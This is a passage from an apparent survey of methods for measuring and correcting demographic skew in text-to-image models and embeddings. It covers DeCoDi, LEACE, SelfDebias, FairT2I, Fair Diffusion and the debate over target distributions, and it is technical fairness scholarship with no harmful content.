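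For each occupation, the researchers generated 200 pictures with the original SDXL model and 200 with DeCoDi, for a total of 1,200. Two people labelled the gender, ethnicity and age of the person in every picture. They saw the pictures in random order and didn't know which version had produced them. The table gives each group's percentage of the labels before and after the correction.

| Apparent group | Nurses (target: gender) | Firefighters (target: ethnicity) | Chief executives (target: age) |
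|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 99.5 → 13 | 1.25 → 0.5 | 0.5 → 3.5 |
| White | 77.75 → 54.5 | 88.5 → 11.25 | 94 → 52.75 |
| Black | 17.25 → 42.25 | 9.75 → 46.75 | 0 → 17.5 |
| Indian | 1.5 → 1.25 | 1.75 → 41.25 | 1 → 10 |
| Asian | 3.5 → 2 | 0 → 0.75 | 5 → 19.75 |
| Young | 71.75 → 9.75 | 68.5 → 26.5 | 1.25 → 87.5 |
| Middle-aged | 26.25 → 56.75 | 31.5 → 72.75 | 43 → 12 |
| Elderly | 2 → 33.5 | 0 → 0.75 | 55.75 → 0.5 |

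The correction was strong enough to change nurses from almost all women to 87% men, and chief executives from mostly elderly to mostly young. The researchers acknowledge that the chief executives ended up about as biased as before, in a different direction, but the share in the largest age group rose from 56% to 88%.

Every correction also changed an attribute it didn't target. Some of these unintended changes probably come from the word lists. The list for nurses includes "young female", and the share of young nurses fell by 62 percentage points. But the list for firefighters contains no words about age, and the share of young firefighters still fell from 68.5% to 26.5%, which looks more like a learned correlation. The researchers suspect that the attributes are entangled inside the model. Rerunning the nurse test without the word "young" would show how much of the age change comes from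 the list.

They also describe the side effects as further reductions in bias. That seems fair for the chief executives' ethnicity, since the original model drew no Black executives, but doubtful for the firefighters' age, where a 68.5% young majority became a 72.75% middle-aged majority.

Some of the labels are uncertain. The two annotators agreed on the gender of 99% of the original nurses, but on the age of only 50% of the original chief executives, so the starting figure of 55.75% elderly is rough. For firefighters, agreement on ethnicity fell from 96% before the correction to 74% after it. The researchers suspect that the corrected faces mix features of several groups, the problem EquiSteer's removal step addresses.

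### Why pushing away can overshoot

DeCoDi pushes every picture of a nurse away from showing a woman. Its formula doesn't depend on how many women have already appeared, so the push doesn't stop at an even split.

A simple model shows how sensitive the result is to the strength of the push. Suppose each picture has a gender score that varies with the starting noise, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Scores above zero produce a woman. If the average score is m and the correction subtracts s, then:

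share of women = Φ(m − s)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For 99.5% women, m is 2.58, so a push of 2.58 gives an even split. DeCoDi's result of 13% women corresponds to a push of about 3.7, which is 1.4 times the push needed for balance. Each prompt also needs its own push, because one that balances nurses is far too strong for a less skewed occupation.

Self-discovery and Embedding Arithmetic avoid this because they steer each picture toward a randomly drawn group. In the same model, half of the pictures are pushed toward men and half are pushed equally strongly toward women, so the share of women is ½ Φ(m − s) + ½ Φ(m + s). The table compares the two approaches.

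| Women before correction | Every picture pushed 2.58 toward men | Half pushed 5 toward men, half pushed 5 toward women |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 50% |

When one of the two vectors is drawn at random, a stronger push brings the share closer to the target without overshooting it, as long as the vectors are equally effective. The system can therefore use a strong push without knowing how skewed the prompt was, although a very strong one can spoil the pictures. A weak push leaves some of the original skew, as with the nurses in self-discovery.

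Pushing away from one group does not determine which group replaces it. With DeCoDi, the generated firefighters became mostly Black or Indian, and fewer than 1% were Asian. A target distribution therefore has to specify the groups and the share of each.

Random draws don't remove entanglement, though. If the vector for men also makes people older, the set could contain equal numbers of men and women, but the men would be old and the women young. Gender and age might even look balanced when counted separately.

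### What remains after removing a direction

Adding a gender vector can have side effects, so an alternative is to remove gender from the embedding, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did for neutral words. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested how much gender information remained in the corrected embeddings. They also tested a version of GloVe trained to concentrate gender in one coordinate, which users could then delete.

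They took the 500 words that originally leaned most toward men and the 500 that leaned most toward women, excluding words gendered by definition. A program then sorted the words into two clusters by their corrected embeddings, without gender labels. For the embeddings of Bolukbasi and colleagues, the clusters matched the original lean of 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the correction. For the modified GloVe, the clusters matched 85.6%.

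In another test, the researchers trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 words and used it to predict the original lean of 4,000 others. It was 88.9% accurate on the projected embeddings and 96.5% on the modified GloVe.

Projection changes only a small part of most embeddings. An occupation word with the average absolute cosine of 0.08 to the gender direction loses only 0.08², or 0.6%, of its squared length when that direction is removed. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", which also leaned toward women before the projection. A system that learns to treat one of these words differently may therefore do the same with the others. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction can measure a word's association with gender but doesn't determine it.

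Neighbours are imperfect evidence of bias, because words such as "nurse" and "caregiver" may be close simply because the jobs are similar. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) notes that "chemist" may look male by this test just because it is close to other scientific words that used to lean male. Similarities in topic may also partly explain the classifier's accuracy. Still, the test shows that a system could recover much of the old gender pattern from embeddings whose gender score is zero.

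### Removing every linear trace

Ravfogel and colleagues extended projection with a method called iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the embeddings.
2. Remove the direction the classifier uses.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common group.

The researchers call the result linear guarding. In GloVe, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%. Removing learned directions also worked much better than removing hand-picked ones. A linear classifier was 54.4% accurate after the researchers removed ten learned directions, but 80.7% accurate after they removed the directions of ten hand-picked pairs such as "she" and "he".

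Each round can also remove useful information. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found that one projection is enough if it removes the difference between the two groups' averages, whereas the iterative method needs 10 to 15. Many steering methods add this same difference vector. The iterative method did better on two of three association tests, but adding random projections to the single projection gave similar gains, so some of the iterative method's apparent success had nothing to do with gender.

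*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that gender is linearly guarded if and only if women and men have the same average embedding. Linear guarding means that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess under the standard training losses. A linear classifier computes a score w · x + b, so equal average embeddings give equal average scores for every choice of w and b.

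This helps explain why Zhao and colleagues could still read gender from CLIP after removing one classifier's direction. Removing that direction doesn't necessarily make the averages equal.

LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the embeddings:

new x = x − W⁺PW (x − μ)

The matrix W rescales the space so that the embeddings vary equally in every direction. P then picks out the direction in which the groups' averages differ, W⁺ undoes the rescaling, and μ is the overall average. The guarantee is exact only for the data used in the calculation.

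The researchers tested this on short biographies encoded by BERT, with a classifier that predicts each person's profession. They measured how differently the classifier recognized women and men in the same profession, such as female and male nurses. Erasure reduced this gap across professions from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they trained a new profession classifier on the erased embeddings, the gap rose again to 0.158, so linear guarding evidently doesn't ensure equal treatment within a profession.

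*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) shows that even a linear model can leak the erased attribute if it has more than two output classes, because another classifier may be able to recover the attribute from the model's predictions.

### Why erasing gender can reveal it among nurses

Ravfogel and colleagues warned that gender could be hidden across a whole dataset but still readable among nurses alone. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) later proved that linear methods cannot avoid this when gender is associated with the task and the embeddings keep a linear signal for the task.

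A hypothetical group has equal numbers of nurses and surgeons, and 90% of the nurses and 10% of the surgeons are women. An embedding has a "nurse score" of 1 for every nurse and 0 for every surgeon, so the score contains no gender information within either job. Women still have a higher average score than men because more of them are nurses. The table shows one way to make the averages equal.

| | Before erasure | After erasure |
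|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 1 | 0.2 |
| Male nurses | 1 | 1 |
| Female surgeons | 0 | −0.8 |
| Male surgeons | 0 | 0 |
| Average for all women | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Average for all men | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Gender is now linearly guarded in the whole group, but the score separates female nurses from male nurses perfectly. Avoiding this difference within each job would require giving nurses and surgeons the same average score, which would make the score useless for telling the jobs apart.

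He and colleagues therefore remove the difference between groups within each task label. They tested this on chest X-rays, aiming to detect a collapsed lung while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube. A classifier's score is the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. Ordinary erasure lowered a linear classifier's score for the collapsed lung from 0.907 to 0.731, while erasure within each diagnosis lowered it only to 0.865. Both methods left the tube about equally detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. In face photographs, where most pairs of attributes were only weakly associated, the new method made little difference on average.

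In an image generator, erasing gender within each occupation would remove the differences between female and male nurses but keep the general association between nurses and women. That association is usually what a demographic correction is meant to change.

### Nonlinear readers

All these guarantees cover only linear classifiers. Suppose the embeddings of women are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those of men are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with equal numbers at each point. Both groups average (0, 0), so gender is linearly guarded. But multiplying the two coordinates gives 1 for every woman and −1 for every man, so a nonlinear classifier can still recover gender.

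Real embeddings also contain a lot of nonlinear information. A small neural network still recovered the original gender lean of words with 85.0% accuracy after 35 rounds of iterative projection, and with 81.6% accuracy after the single projection of Haghighatkhah and colleagues. A study by He and colleagues found the same problem in CLIP and three other image encoders. After linear erasure, linear classifiers scored between 0.538 and 0.554 on face attributes, but neural networks scored between 0.863 and 0.903.

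This is a serious limit for image generators, because the network that reads the prompt's embedding is nonlinear. It may still recover gender from an embedding that passes a linear test, so the generated pictures must be checked too.

Nonlinear erasure is possible but reduces usefulness more. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) remove nonlinear information gradually and measure how much usefulness is lost along the way. The loss was smaller for more capable models, whose embeddings keep different attributes better separated.

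*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) trains an encoder to turn each embedding x into a new vector z, and a decoder to rebuild x from z and the person's gender. Training penalizes errors in rebuilding x and any statistical dependence between z and gender. Because the decoder gets the gender separately, z only needs to contain the other information in x. The decoder can also steer an embedding by rebuilding it with a different gender.

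On the BERT biographies, a classifier could then predict gender with only about 56% accuracy, which is close to chance, and profession with about 74%. At a similar level of erasure, the two versions of Obliviator kept profession accuracy at 56% and 61%. This is a large improvement, but the theoretical guarantee requires perfect reconstruction, complete independence between z and gender, and other content that is independent of gender. If profession and gender are associated, keeping all the information about profession also keeps some about gender. Simai and colleagues state that erasure does not guarantee fairness.

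### Black women and other combinations

A set of 50 Black men and 50 white women is evenly split by gender and by race, so counting each attribute separately can't reveal that it contains no Black women.

DeCoDi's nurses show the same problem in real data. Before the correction, 99.5% of the nurses were labelled female and 17.25% were labelled Black. Only 0.5% were not labelled female, so at least 16.75% were labelled both Black and female. After the correction, the share labelled Black more than doubled, but only 13% of the nurses were labelled female, so the share labelled both Black and female fell to at most 13%.

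*Mitigate One, Skew Another?* (2025) studied such interactions more widely. The researchers corrected eight kinds of bias one at a time for 26 occupation prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and found that correcting one can make another worse. Their tool, BiasConnect, estimates how much each correction affects the other attributes. A companion method, InterMit, uses these estimates to correct several attributes together and warns the user when correcting one worsens another.

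A system can also sample a combination such as "Black woman" from a joint target distribution, instead of sampling gender and ethnicity separately, where the two corrections might interfere. Embedding Arithmetic includes vectors for such combinations. Checking the results still requires counting each combination, which takes many more pictures. Two genders, four ethnic groups and three age groups make 24 combinations. Even if all 24 are equally likely, a set of 100 pictures has about a 30% chance of missing at least one.

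## Finding biases without naming an attribute first

Counting every combination of gender, ethnicity and age misses any attribute left off the list. Example words have the same limit, because they can only find attributes that someone thought to give examples of. In *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019) point out that an expert in the United States might never think to test Indian surnames for caste bias. Programs can instead cluster words or pictures, use a language model to suggest likely biases, or search for prompts that produce skewed pictures. All of these methods still rely on people at some step, often to name a result.

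### Clustering first names

The algorithm of Swinger and colleagues starts with a word embedding and a list of first names from US Social Security records. It doesn't need data on anyone's gender, ethnicity or age.

1. Remove names with another common use, such as "May" and "Virginia", and cluster the rest into 12 groups by their embeddings.
2. Cluster the 30,000 most frequent lower-case words into 64 categories, which turn out to cover topics such as food and occupations.
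3. For each group of names and each category, pick the three words with the highest association score.
4. Test whether the association is stronger than chance would produce.

The score in step 3 is:

(X − μ) · (w − A)

Here X is the average embedding of the names in the group, μ is the average over all 12 groups, w is the word's embedding and A is the average of its category. A word scores high if it differs from other words in its category in the same way that the group's names differ from other names.

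The best three words out of hundreds would score fairly high even in a random embedding. To account for this, in step 4 the program rotates all the word embeddings at random, which keeps their positions relative to one another but destroys any relation to the names. It then picks the best three words again. It repeats the rotation and selection 10,000 times, and the p-value is the share of rotations that score at least as high as the real embedding. Because there are up to 768 tests, the researchers also use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to keep the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings below 5%.

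The algorithm found 235 significant associations in word2vec, 160 in fastText and 442 in GloVe. For the top 12 categories in each embedding, crowd workers matched words to the groups of names they thought society would associate with those words. Their most common choice agreed with the algorithm for 72% of the associations in word2vec, 80% in fastText and 48% in GloVe. They had about eight groups to choose from, so even 48% is well above chance. But these workers already recognized the groups, because the researchers had first tested workers on 36 names and included only the 37% who placed more than half of them in the right group.

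The researchers identified the groups only afterwards, using population statistics. One group was 70% Hispanic, another was 98% female with an average birth year of 1968, and a third consisted of Israeli names. No group of first names represented Asian Americans, even when the researchers asked for more groups, but surnames produced one that included "Yu" and "Nakamura". Using first names had therefore limited which groups the algorithm could find.

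### SelfDebias: clustering generated pictures

SelfDebias, the method in *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, both finds clusters and evens them out. It has three modules.

The semantic projection module generates 2,000 pictures from one prompt, such as "A face of a person", and saves the activations at the U-Net's bottleneck. These activations don't cluster by gender on their own. A small trained network therefore converts each activation into something close to the CLIP embedding of the finished picture. This makes it possible to estimate, partway through generation, what kind of picture will result.

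The semantic mode discovery module clusters the converted activations. It chooses the number of clusters with the silhouette score, which for one picture is:

(b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is a picture's average distance to the other pictures in its cluster, and b is its average distance to the pictures in the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means the clusters are compact and well separated. The best average score usually comes from two to five clusters. The module then splits each cluster further, for up to three levels, without creating clusters with less than 5% of the pictures.

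Each final cluster gets a target share proportional to 1 / (depth + 1), where depth is the number of splits that produced it from the original cluster. Suppose men stay in one cluster at depth 0 and women end up in four clusters at depth 2. The men's cluster has a weight of 1 and the women's clusters have a combined weight of 4 × 1/3, so the target is 43% men, a figure that results from how the clusters split and that nobody chose.

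The self-debias module works during generation, on a batch of pictures. It compares each picture's vector z with the cluster centers:

pⱼ = exp(8 cos(z, cⱼ)) / Σ exp(8 cos(z, cₖ))

Averaging pⱼ over the batch gives Pⱼ, the estimated share of cluster j. The module compares these shares with the targets Uⱼ:

loss = Σ Pⱼ log(Pⱼ / Uⱼ)

The loss is zero when the shares match the targets. At each denoising step, the system adjusts the activations slightly to reduce the loss. Because the loss depends only on averages, a batch of people who all look halfway between the clusters would have as low a loss as an even mix. The researchers report that the method mostly pushes pictures near the boundary into the other cluster.

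The table gives the fairness discrepancy, with equal shares as the target. H-Guidance is an earlier method that needs the attribute to be specified in advance.

| Attribute | No correction | SelfDebias | H-Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, with two clusters | 0.317 | 0.009 | 0.024 |
| Gender, with more clusters | 0.317 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| Race, with more clusters | 0.387 | 0.237 | 0.188 |
| Age, with more clusters | 0.488 | 0.272 | 0.194 |

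With two clusters, the gap between men and women fell from 45 percentage points to about 1. Race and age improved less, and correcting them made the pictures worse. FID, a standard measure of picture quality where lower is better, rose from 72 to 87 with more clusters but was 71 with two. Clusters found with the prompt "a photo of a person" also reduced the gender gap for occupations, from 78 points to 18 for doctors and from 86 to 6 for librarians.

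The clusters come without names, so the researchers named them by looking at sample pictures. Of five clusters of faces, one contained mostly men, one mostly people with darker skin and one mostly people with Asian features. The other two were mixed. The prompt also largely replaces the example words used elsewhere, since pictures of faces can't differ much in anything except the people.

With broader prompts, the clusters have less to do with people. For "a photo of food on a table", the larger cluster contained vegetables and the smaller one burgers, and the correction raised the number of burgers in a sample from one to five. For "a peaceful moment", 20 of 32 sample pictures showed no people, and the correction reduced this to 16. A fair coin tossed 32 times gives a split at least as uneven as 20 to 12 about one time in five, so this example is weak evidence of a skew. The researchers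 write that people were overrepresented, but their own counts show the opposite, so they apparently described the cluster the wrong way round.

### RAIGen: looking for rare features

Clustering assigns each picture to one group, so attributes that cut across each other, such as gender and race, compete for the same clusters. Sreelatha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAIGen*, avoid this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. One picture can then have several features. The system ranks features by:

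score = distinctiveness × (1 − frequency)

Frequency is how often the feature is active across the pictures from a prompt. Distinctiveness is how far the pictures that activate the feature are from the average picture in CLIP's embedding space, and it helps exclude rare features that are only noise. Both range from 0 to 1.

The language model GPT-5.2 names each feature. For doctors in SDXL, the features included "female doctor", "doctor in a framed portrait" and "doctor with a medical chart in the background". In a study of Stable Diffusion 1.4, 25 people counted how often the top six attributes appeared in sets of ten pictures. The average was 1.2 for doctors and 2.6 for sheriffs, so the features were uncommon. But a shortage of women and a shortage of picture frames can get the same score. The method also misses groups that the generator never learned to draw, and these may need the most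 attention.

### Asking a language model what might be biased

A language model can suggest attributes in words, so any bias found this way already has a name. *OpenBias* (D'Incà et al., 2024) uses a language model to propose possible biases for each caption. An image generator then draws pictures from the captions, and a visual question-answering model checks how common each proposed attribute is in the pictures. *TIBET* (2024) also identifies likely biases for each prompt, and tests them with counterfactual versions of the prompt.

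This approach can only confirm biases that the language model proposes. *MineTheGap* gives examples that OpenBias missed. For "A hedgehog nestled in a handwoven rattan basket", OpenBias proposed the type of animal and the basket's material, then discarded both because the caption already specified them. Across 200 prompts that MineTheGap had selected as biased, OpenBias proposed only 19 different kinds of bias.

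Cai, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDebias*, show the pictures to the model before it makes its suggestions. Gemini 2.5 Flash receives prompts with a few generated pictures and lists suspicious attributes, along with alternatives to replace them. The system keeps an attribute only if it appears at least three times and passes this test:

share of pictures with the attribute − expected share > 0.6

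The system then retrains the generator, using a version of CLIP to reward the alternatives and penalize the original attribute.

The researchers tested AutoDebias on 17 biases that they had planted in generators. For example, a prompt with the words "president" and "writing" produced a bald man with a red tie. With ten pictures as input, AutoDebias detected 91.6% of cases, compared with 31.1% for OpenBias. The OpenBias average covers only two of the five categories, because the researchers had no results for it in the others. AutoDebias averaged 97% on those two.

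Planted biases are much easier to detect than ordinary demographic skew, because they affect about 90% of the pictures and are often peculiar. The threshold of 0.6 is also too high for gender. If the expected share of women is 50%, a set of nurse pictures with no men scores only 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the system would not flag it.

After correction, the planted attributes still appeared in 12%, 16% or 20% of pictures, depending on which of three models judged them. The differences between the models' results were sometimes much larger. After self-discovery, a method used for comparison, two models detected the planted racial bias in 95% of pictures and the third detected it in none. The choice of judging model can therefore determine the result.

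### FairT2I: a correction written into the prompt

In *FairT2I*, Sakurai and Sato (2025) use a language model, given only the prompt, to list attributes and their possible values, such as "male", "female" and "non-binary" for gender. The system draws a value at random for each attribute and adds it to the prompt, for example "a portrait photo of a computer programmer, gender: non-binary".

The probability of each value z for a prompt y comes from a Boltzmann distribution:

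p(z | y) = exp(s(y, z) / T) / Σ exp(s(y, z′) / T)

The score s can be the logarithm of a group's share in employment statistics. At T = 1, the distribution then matches those statistics, and a higher temperature T moves it toward equal shares. In the United States, 87% of registered nurses are women, so T = 1 gives 87% women, T = 2 gives 72%, and a very high T gives nearly 50%. The researchers used equal shares in their experiments.

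Twenty people rated the diversity of pictures for a sample of occupations on a scale from 1 to 5. The average diversity rating rose from 2.79 to 3.92 with lists from GPT-4o, while the rating for fit to the prompt fell from 4.08 to 3.79.

The correction can only draw values on the list. DeepSeek-V3 listed a single gender for 35 of 131 occupations. With its lists, at least 94% of the generated nurses were still women, about the same as without correction, while at least 45% were men with GPT-4o's lists. Both language models date from 2024, and newer ones may write more complete lists.

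The instructions also influence the lists. They include gender, race and age as an example of the desired format, and GPT-4o listed all three for the prompt "inspiration", which doesn't mention people. The resulting pictures no longer reflected the prompt. In this case, the attributes came from the researchers' example, which worked much like a set of example words.

### Searching for prompts instead of attributes

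Bias-Guided Prompt Search, the method in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, needs a named attribute from the start. What it discovers is the wording that brings out a skew. Its inputs are a language model with instructions not to mention gender, and a classifier that reads gender from the image generator's activations. It looks for prompts with a high value of:

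log P(prompt) + λ × log(average probability of the chosen gender)

P(prompt) is the probability that the language model would write the prompt, and including it keeps the text readable. The average covers ten starting noises, so a prompt can't score well because of a single image. The search builds the prompt one token at a time, keeps ten promising beginnings at each step, and stops after at most 20 tokens. The parameter λ sets how much skew matters compared with natural wording.

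The table shows the percentage of SDXL's pictures that a classifier assigned to each gender.

| Source of the prompts | Men, when searching for men | Women, when searching for women |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 73% | 25% |
| Language model with instructions to bias the picture subtly | 90% | 50% |
| Prompt search, λ = 200 | 95% | 83% |

The 95% figure is only slightly higher than simple instructions achieved. The result for women is more impressive, because the search found wording that reversed the generator's usual skew. The researchers first removed prompts that revealed the person's gender (20% of those found for men and 36% of those found for women). Their filter may have missed some, since one published example describes a doctor "deeply committed to her patient's well-being".

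The search did worse than the instructed language model on FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5. For men, the instructed model reached 81% and 79%, while the best searches reached 68% and 71%. Those searches used only one starting noise per prompt to save computing time, which may explain some of the difference.

The discovered prompts are still useful for checking corrected models. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, adding "with intense focus" to a prompt for a scientist raised the share of men from 65% to 95%. One corrected version of the model produced 49% men with ordinary occupation prompts but 76% with discovered prompts. Further training on discovered prompts reduced the share of men from 71% to 47% in a later test with λ = 100.

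### Who gives a finding its name

The methods differ in what people supply and when a finding gets its name.

| Method | People supply | Who names the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Swinger and colleagues | A list of names and the number of groups | Researchers, afterwards, with population statistics |
| SelfDebias | A prompt and limits on splitting clusters | Researchers, afterwards, from sample pictures |
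| RAIGen | A prompt | A language model, from the pictures that activate a feature most |
| OpenBias | Captions | A language model, before it checks any pictures |
| AutoDebias | Prompts and a threshold | A vision-language model, from a few pictures |
| FairT2I | A prompt, instructions and a target distribution | A language model, without seeing pictures |
| Prompt search | An attribute and a trained classifier | Researchers, before the search |

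A name can be accurate and still leave out something important. Suppose a system generates 1,000 pictures of "a person at work" and finds two clusters that separate indoor from outdoor scenes perfectly:

| | Indoors | Outdoors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 420 | 60 | 480 |
| Men | 280 | 240 | 520 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The names "indoors" and "outdoors" are correct for all 1,000 pictures, while "women" and "men" would be correct for 660. The first pair is clearly better, but it doesn't show that women make up 60% of the people indoors and only 20% of those outdoors.

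A method that evens out clusters without naming them would aim for 500 indoor and 500 outdoor pictures. If the share of women within each setting stays the same, the new set contains 300 women indoors and 100 outdoors. The overall share of women falls from 48% to 40%, so the correction turns a slight gender skew into a larger one.

If the clusters were called "women" and "men", a system that used them to reach 50% women could do so by changing outdoor scenes to indoor ones, until 750 of the 1,000 pictures were indoors. The gender count would be even, but the women would still be mostly indoors. Whether either imbalance needs correcting is a separate decision.

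The most typical pictures are a poor guide to naming the direction between the clusters. If those at one end show women indoors, a person or a vision-language model could reasonably name that end either "women" or "indoors". Pictures of men indoors and women outdoors are more informative, because only one of the two names fits each picture.

One way to separate the explanations is to generate equal numbers of pictures for all four combinations, with prompts such as "a woman working outdoors", and measure where each lies between the cluster centers. Suppose the average positions are:

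| | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| Men | 0.7 | −0.8 |

Changing the setting moves a picture by 1.5 along the direction, while changing the gender moves it by 0.2. The direction therefore represents mainly the setting, with a small gender component. In the original 1,000 pictures, women have an average position of 0.71 and men 0.01. Gender itself accounts for only 0.20 of that 0.70 gap, and the rest is because the generator places women indoors more often. A system would need a joint target for setting and gender to even out the settings while keeping the gender mix.

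The test only covers attributes that someone thinks to include. If the clusters also separated older people from younger ones, these four prompts wouldn't reveal it.

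## Letting a system choose which attribute to correct

A program that can find a skew could also decide what to do about it. The argument for letting it do so has four parts:

1. Skewed pictures do harm.
2. People can't review every prompt.
3. Similarity to attribute directions shows which attribute is skewed.
4. So the system should correct the skew it finds.

The conclusion doesn't follow from finding a skew alone. A supporter of automatic choice also has to show that the skew is wrong for the particular prompt and say what mix of groups to aim for. Most of the disagreement is about these two points.

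### Which skews do harm

The usual argument for harm concerns what large numbers of people see. In *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness*, Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2024) ask readers to imagine an advertisement in which every firefighter is a white man. They hope that pictures of women and men in less typical jobs will encourage young people to follow their interests.

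Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) make a more general argument in *Who Should Be Generated?*, based on characters that language models invent. An invented person has no true gender or ethnicity, so no single character is an error. The pattern over many characters matters, because some groups may rarely or never appear in a role.

Both arguments are much weaker for a picture one person makes for a birthday card. An advertising agency or a child could write the same prompt, "a photo of a firefighter", and the embedding would be identical. Some skews, such as the absence of male nuns, don't seem to harm anyone. The evidence and arguments therefore suggest that some skews do harm in some uses, which isn't enough to justify correcting all of them.

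### Rules instead of reviews

Someone who judged one prompt every ten seconds would get through 2,880 in an eight-hour day, so people can't review every prompt sent to a popular image generator by hand. But they can write rules in advance for software to apply.

Fair Diffusion, the method of Friedrich and colleagues, works this way. Someone fills in a lookup table with concepts such as "firefighter", the groups to balance and their proportions. When a prompt contains a listed concept, the system draws a group at random in those proportions and adds a term to the usual guidance formula:

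guided prediction = usual guided prediction + γ

If the system samples "woman", γ pushes the picture toward "female person" and away from "male person" at each denoising step. If it samples "man", γ pushes the other way. A user could enter an even split, 70% and 30%, or the workforce shares of their country.

The researchers tested an even split between women and men on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 250 pictures of each of about 150 occupations. They counted 46% to 54% women as balanced. The median share of women was within this range both for occupations whose training pictures showed mostly women and for those whose training pictures showed mostly men. Individual occupations still varied, partly because of chance, since even perfect random draws would miss the range for about one occupation in five. "Dishwasher" was an outlier because the word also refers to a machine.

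Fair Diffusion corrected every occupation in this test, whether or not it was skewed. The researchers describe automatic detection of unfairness as a future goal.

| System | Who chooses the attribute | Who chooses the target |
|---|---|---|
| Fair Diffusion | Whoever fills in the lookup table | The same person |
| Embedding Arithmetic | The researchers, for every prompt | The researchers, with equal shares as the default |
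| The system of Nizam and Davis | A language model, guided by the user's goal | The user chooses the type of target, and a language model may supply the numbers |
| Fully automatic selection by similarity | The highest score | A default that a developer has set |

Supporters of automatic choice rightly reply that a hand-written table is partial too. A table of 150 occupations has no row for "someone waiting for a bus", and its author will mostly think of the skews discussed in their own country. Automatic search could find prompts that nobody would have listed.

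This argument supports using similarity to suggest rows, but a person can still decide which ones to add. A system could flag common prompts with unusual scores, generate a few hundred pictures for each to confirm the skew, and pass the results to a reviewer. Each decision would then cover every later use of that prompt. Nobody can review every prompt, so it makes sense to automate the corrections, but that doesn't mean software also has to choose the attributes.

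### Correcting the wrong attribute

There is only limited evidence that similarity can be used to detect skew. *LightFair* found that larger gaps in CLIP distance went with larger gender skews, but it tested one attribute at a time. Choosing among attributes is harder because their raw scores aren't comparable and every additional attribute adds a chance of a false alarm.

Suppose a system compares raw scores for "nurse" and chooses to correct age. It then generates 1,000 nurses with a good mix of ages, but 990 are still women. The system records a successful correction, and the pictures look more varied, so people may be less likely to notice the remaining skew. If the age direction also encodes some gender information, the correction could make the gender skew worse.

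A system can also choose the right attribute but correct it in the wrong direction. Zheng and colleagues asked six leading language models to invent a CEO in the United States, 30 times each. Between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. In CLIP, the embedding of "CEO" is closer to pictures of men. These results don't conflict, because they come from different kinds of models. But if a text encoder associated CEOs with men while the finished system produced mostly women, a correction based on the encoder alone would add more women.

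Drawing groups at random from a target distribution avoids this mistake, because the intended mix stays the same regardless of the embedding's bias. However, this requires a known target.

### Four possible targets

Zheng and colleagues call the lack of a justified target the "missing-target problem". For American chief executives, they give these figures:

| Target | Share of women | Reason for choosing it |
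|---|---|---|
| Workforce shares | 33.0% | Pictures should reflect who has the job now |
| Population shares | 49.8% | Everyone who lives in the country should count equally |
| Equal shares | 50.0% | Every listed group should appear equally often |
| The user's wish | Any | The person who asks for the picture should decide |

The six language models produced more women than any of the three numerical targets, so they skew toward women whichever of those targets is used. For nurses, the direction of the skew can depend on the target.

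Equal shares are a subjective target because they depend on how someone divides people into groups. Sambandham and Schön use them in Embedding Arithmetic to avoid the subjectivity of setting a separate target for each profession. The four ethnic groups in Embedding Arithmetic get 25% each, and the five in EquiSteer get 20% each. The six ethnic descriptions in one Fair Diffusion example would get 17% each. If someone splits one of four groups in two, its combined share rises from 25% to 40%.

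Zheng and colleagues argue for population shares in four steps:

1. State what the output is for. They choose the depiction of present-day public life, as opposed to reconstructing history or simulating a workforce.
2. Decide whose representation counts, and defend that choice. They choose the residents of the place in the prompt. They reject the current workforce because discrimination and unequal access to training help determine who is in it, and an invented character doesn't have to reproduce the results.
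3. Decide how much weight each person gets. They give every resident the same weight, because they see no good reason to do otherwise.
4. Choose the categories and data that turn this into percentages.

Even after these steps, they say that calling a deviation unfair needs a further argument.

The second step is the most open to dispute. Zheng and colleagues adopt the premise that all residents count, and acknowledge that the words "in the United States" don't imply it. One could also argue that pictures of a job should show the people one is likely to meet in it, or that equal shares do more to weaken a stereotype. Population shares also can't apply literally to age, since roughly a fifth of the American chief executives pictured would then be children. The argument is still useful because it shows where people disagree.

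The choice of target has a large effect on the results. Zheng and colleagues generated 51,840 characters with six models, for 12 places and six roles. They measured the distance from the population target with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common:

JSD(p, q) = H((p + q) / 2) − (H(p) + H(q)) / 2

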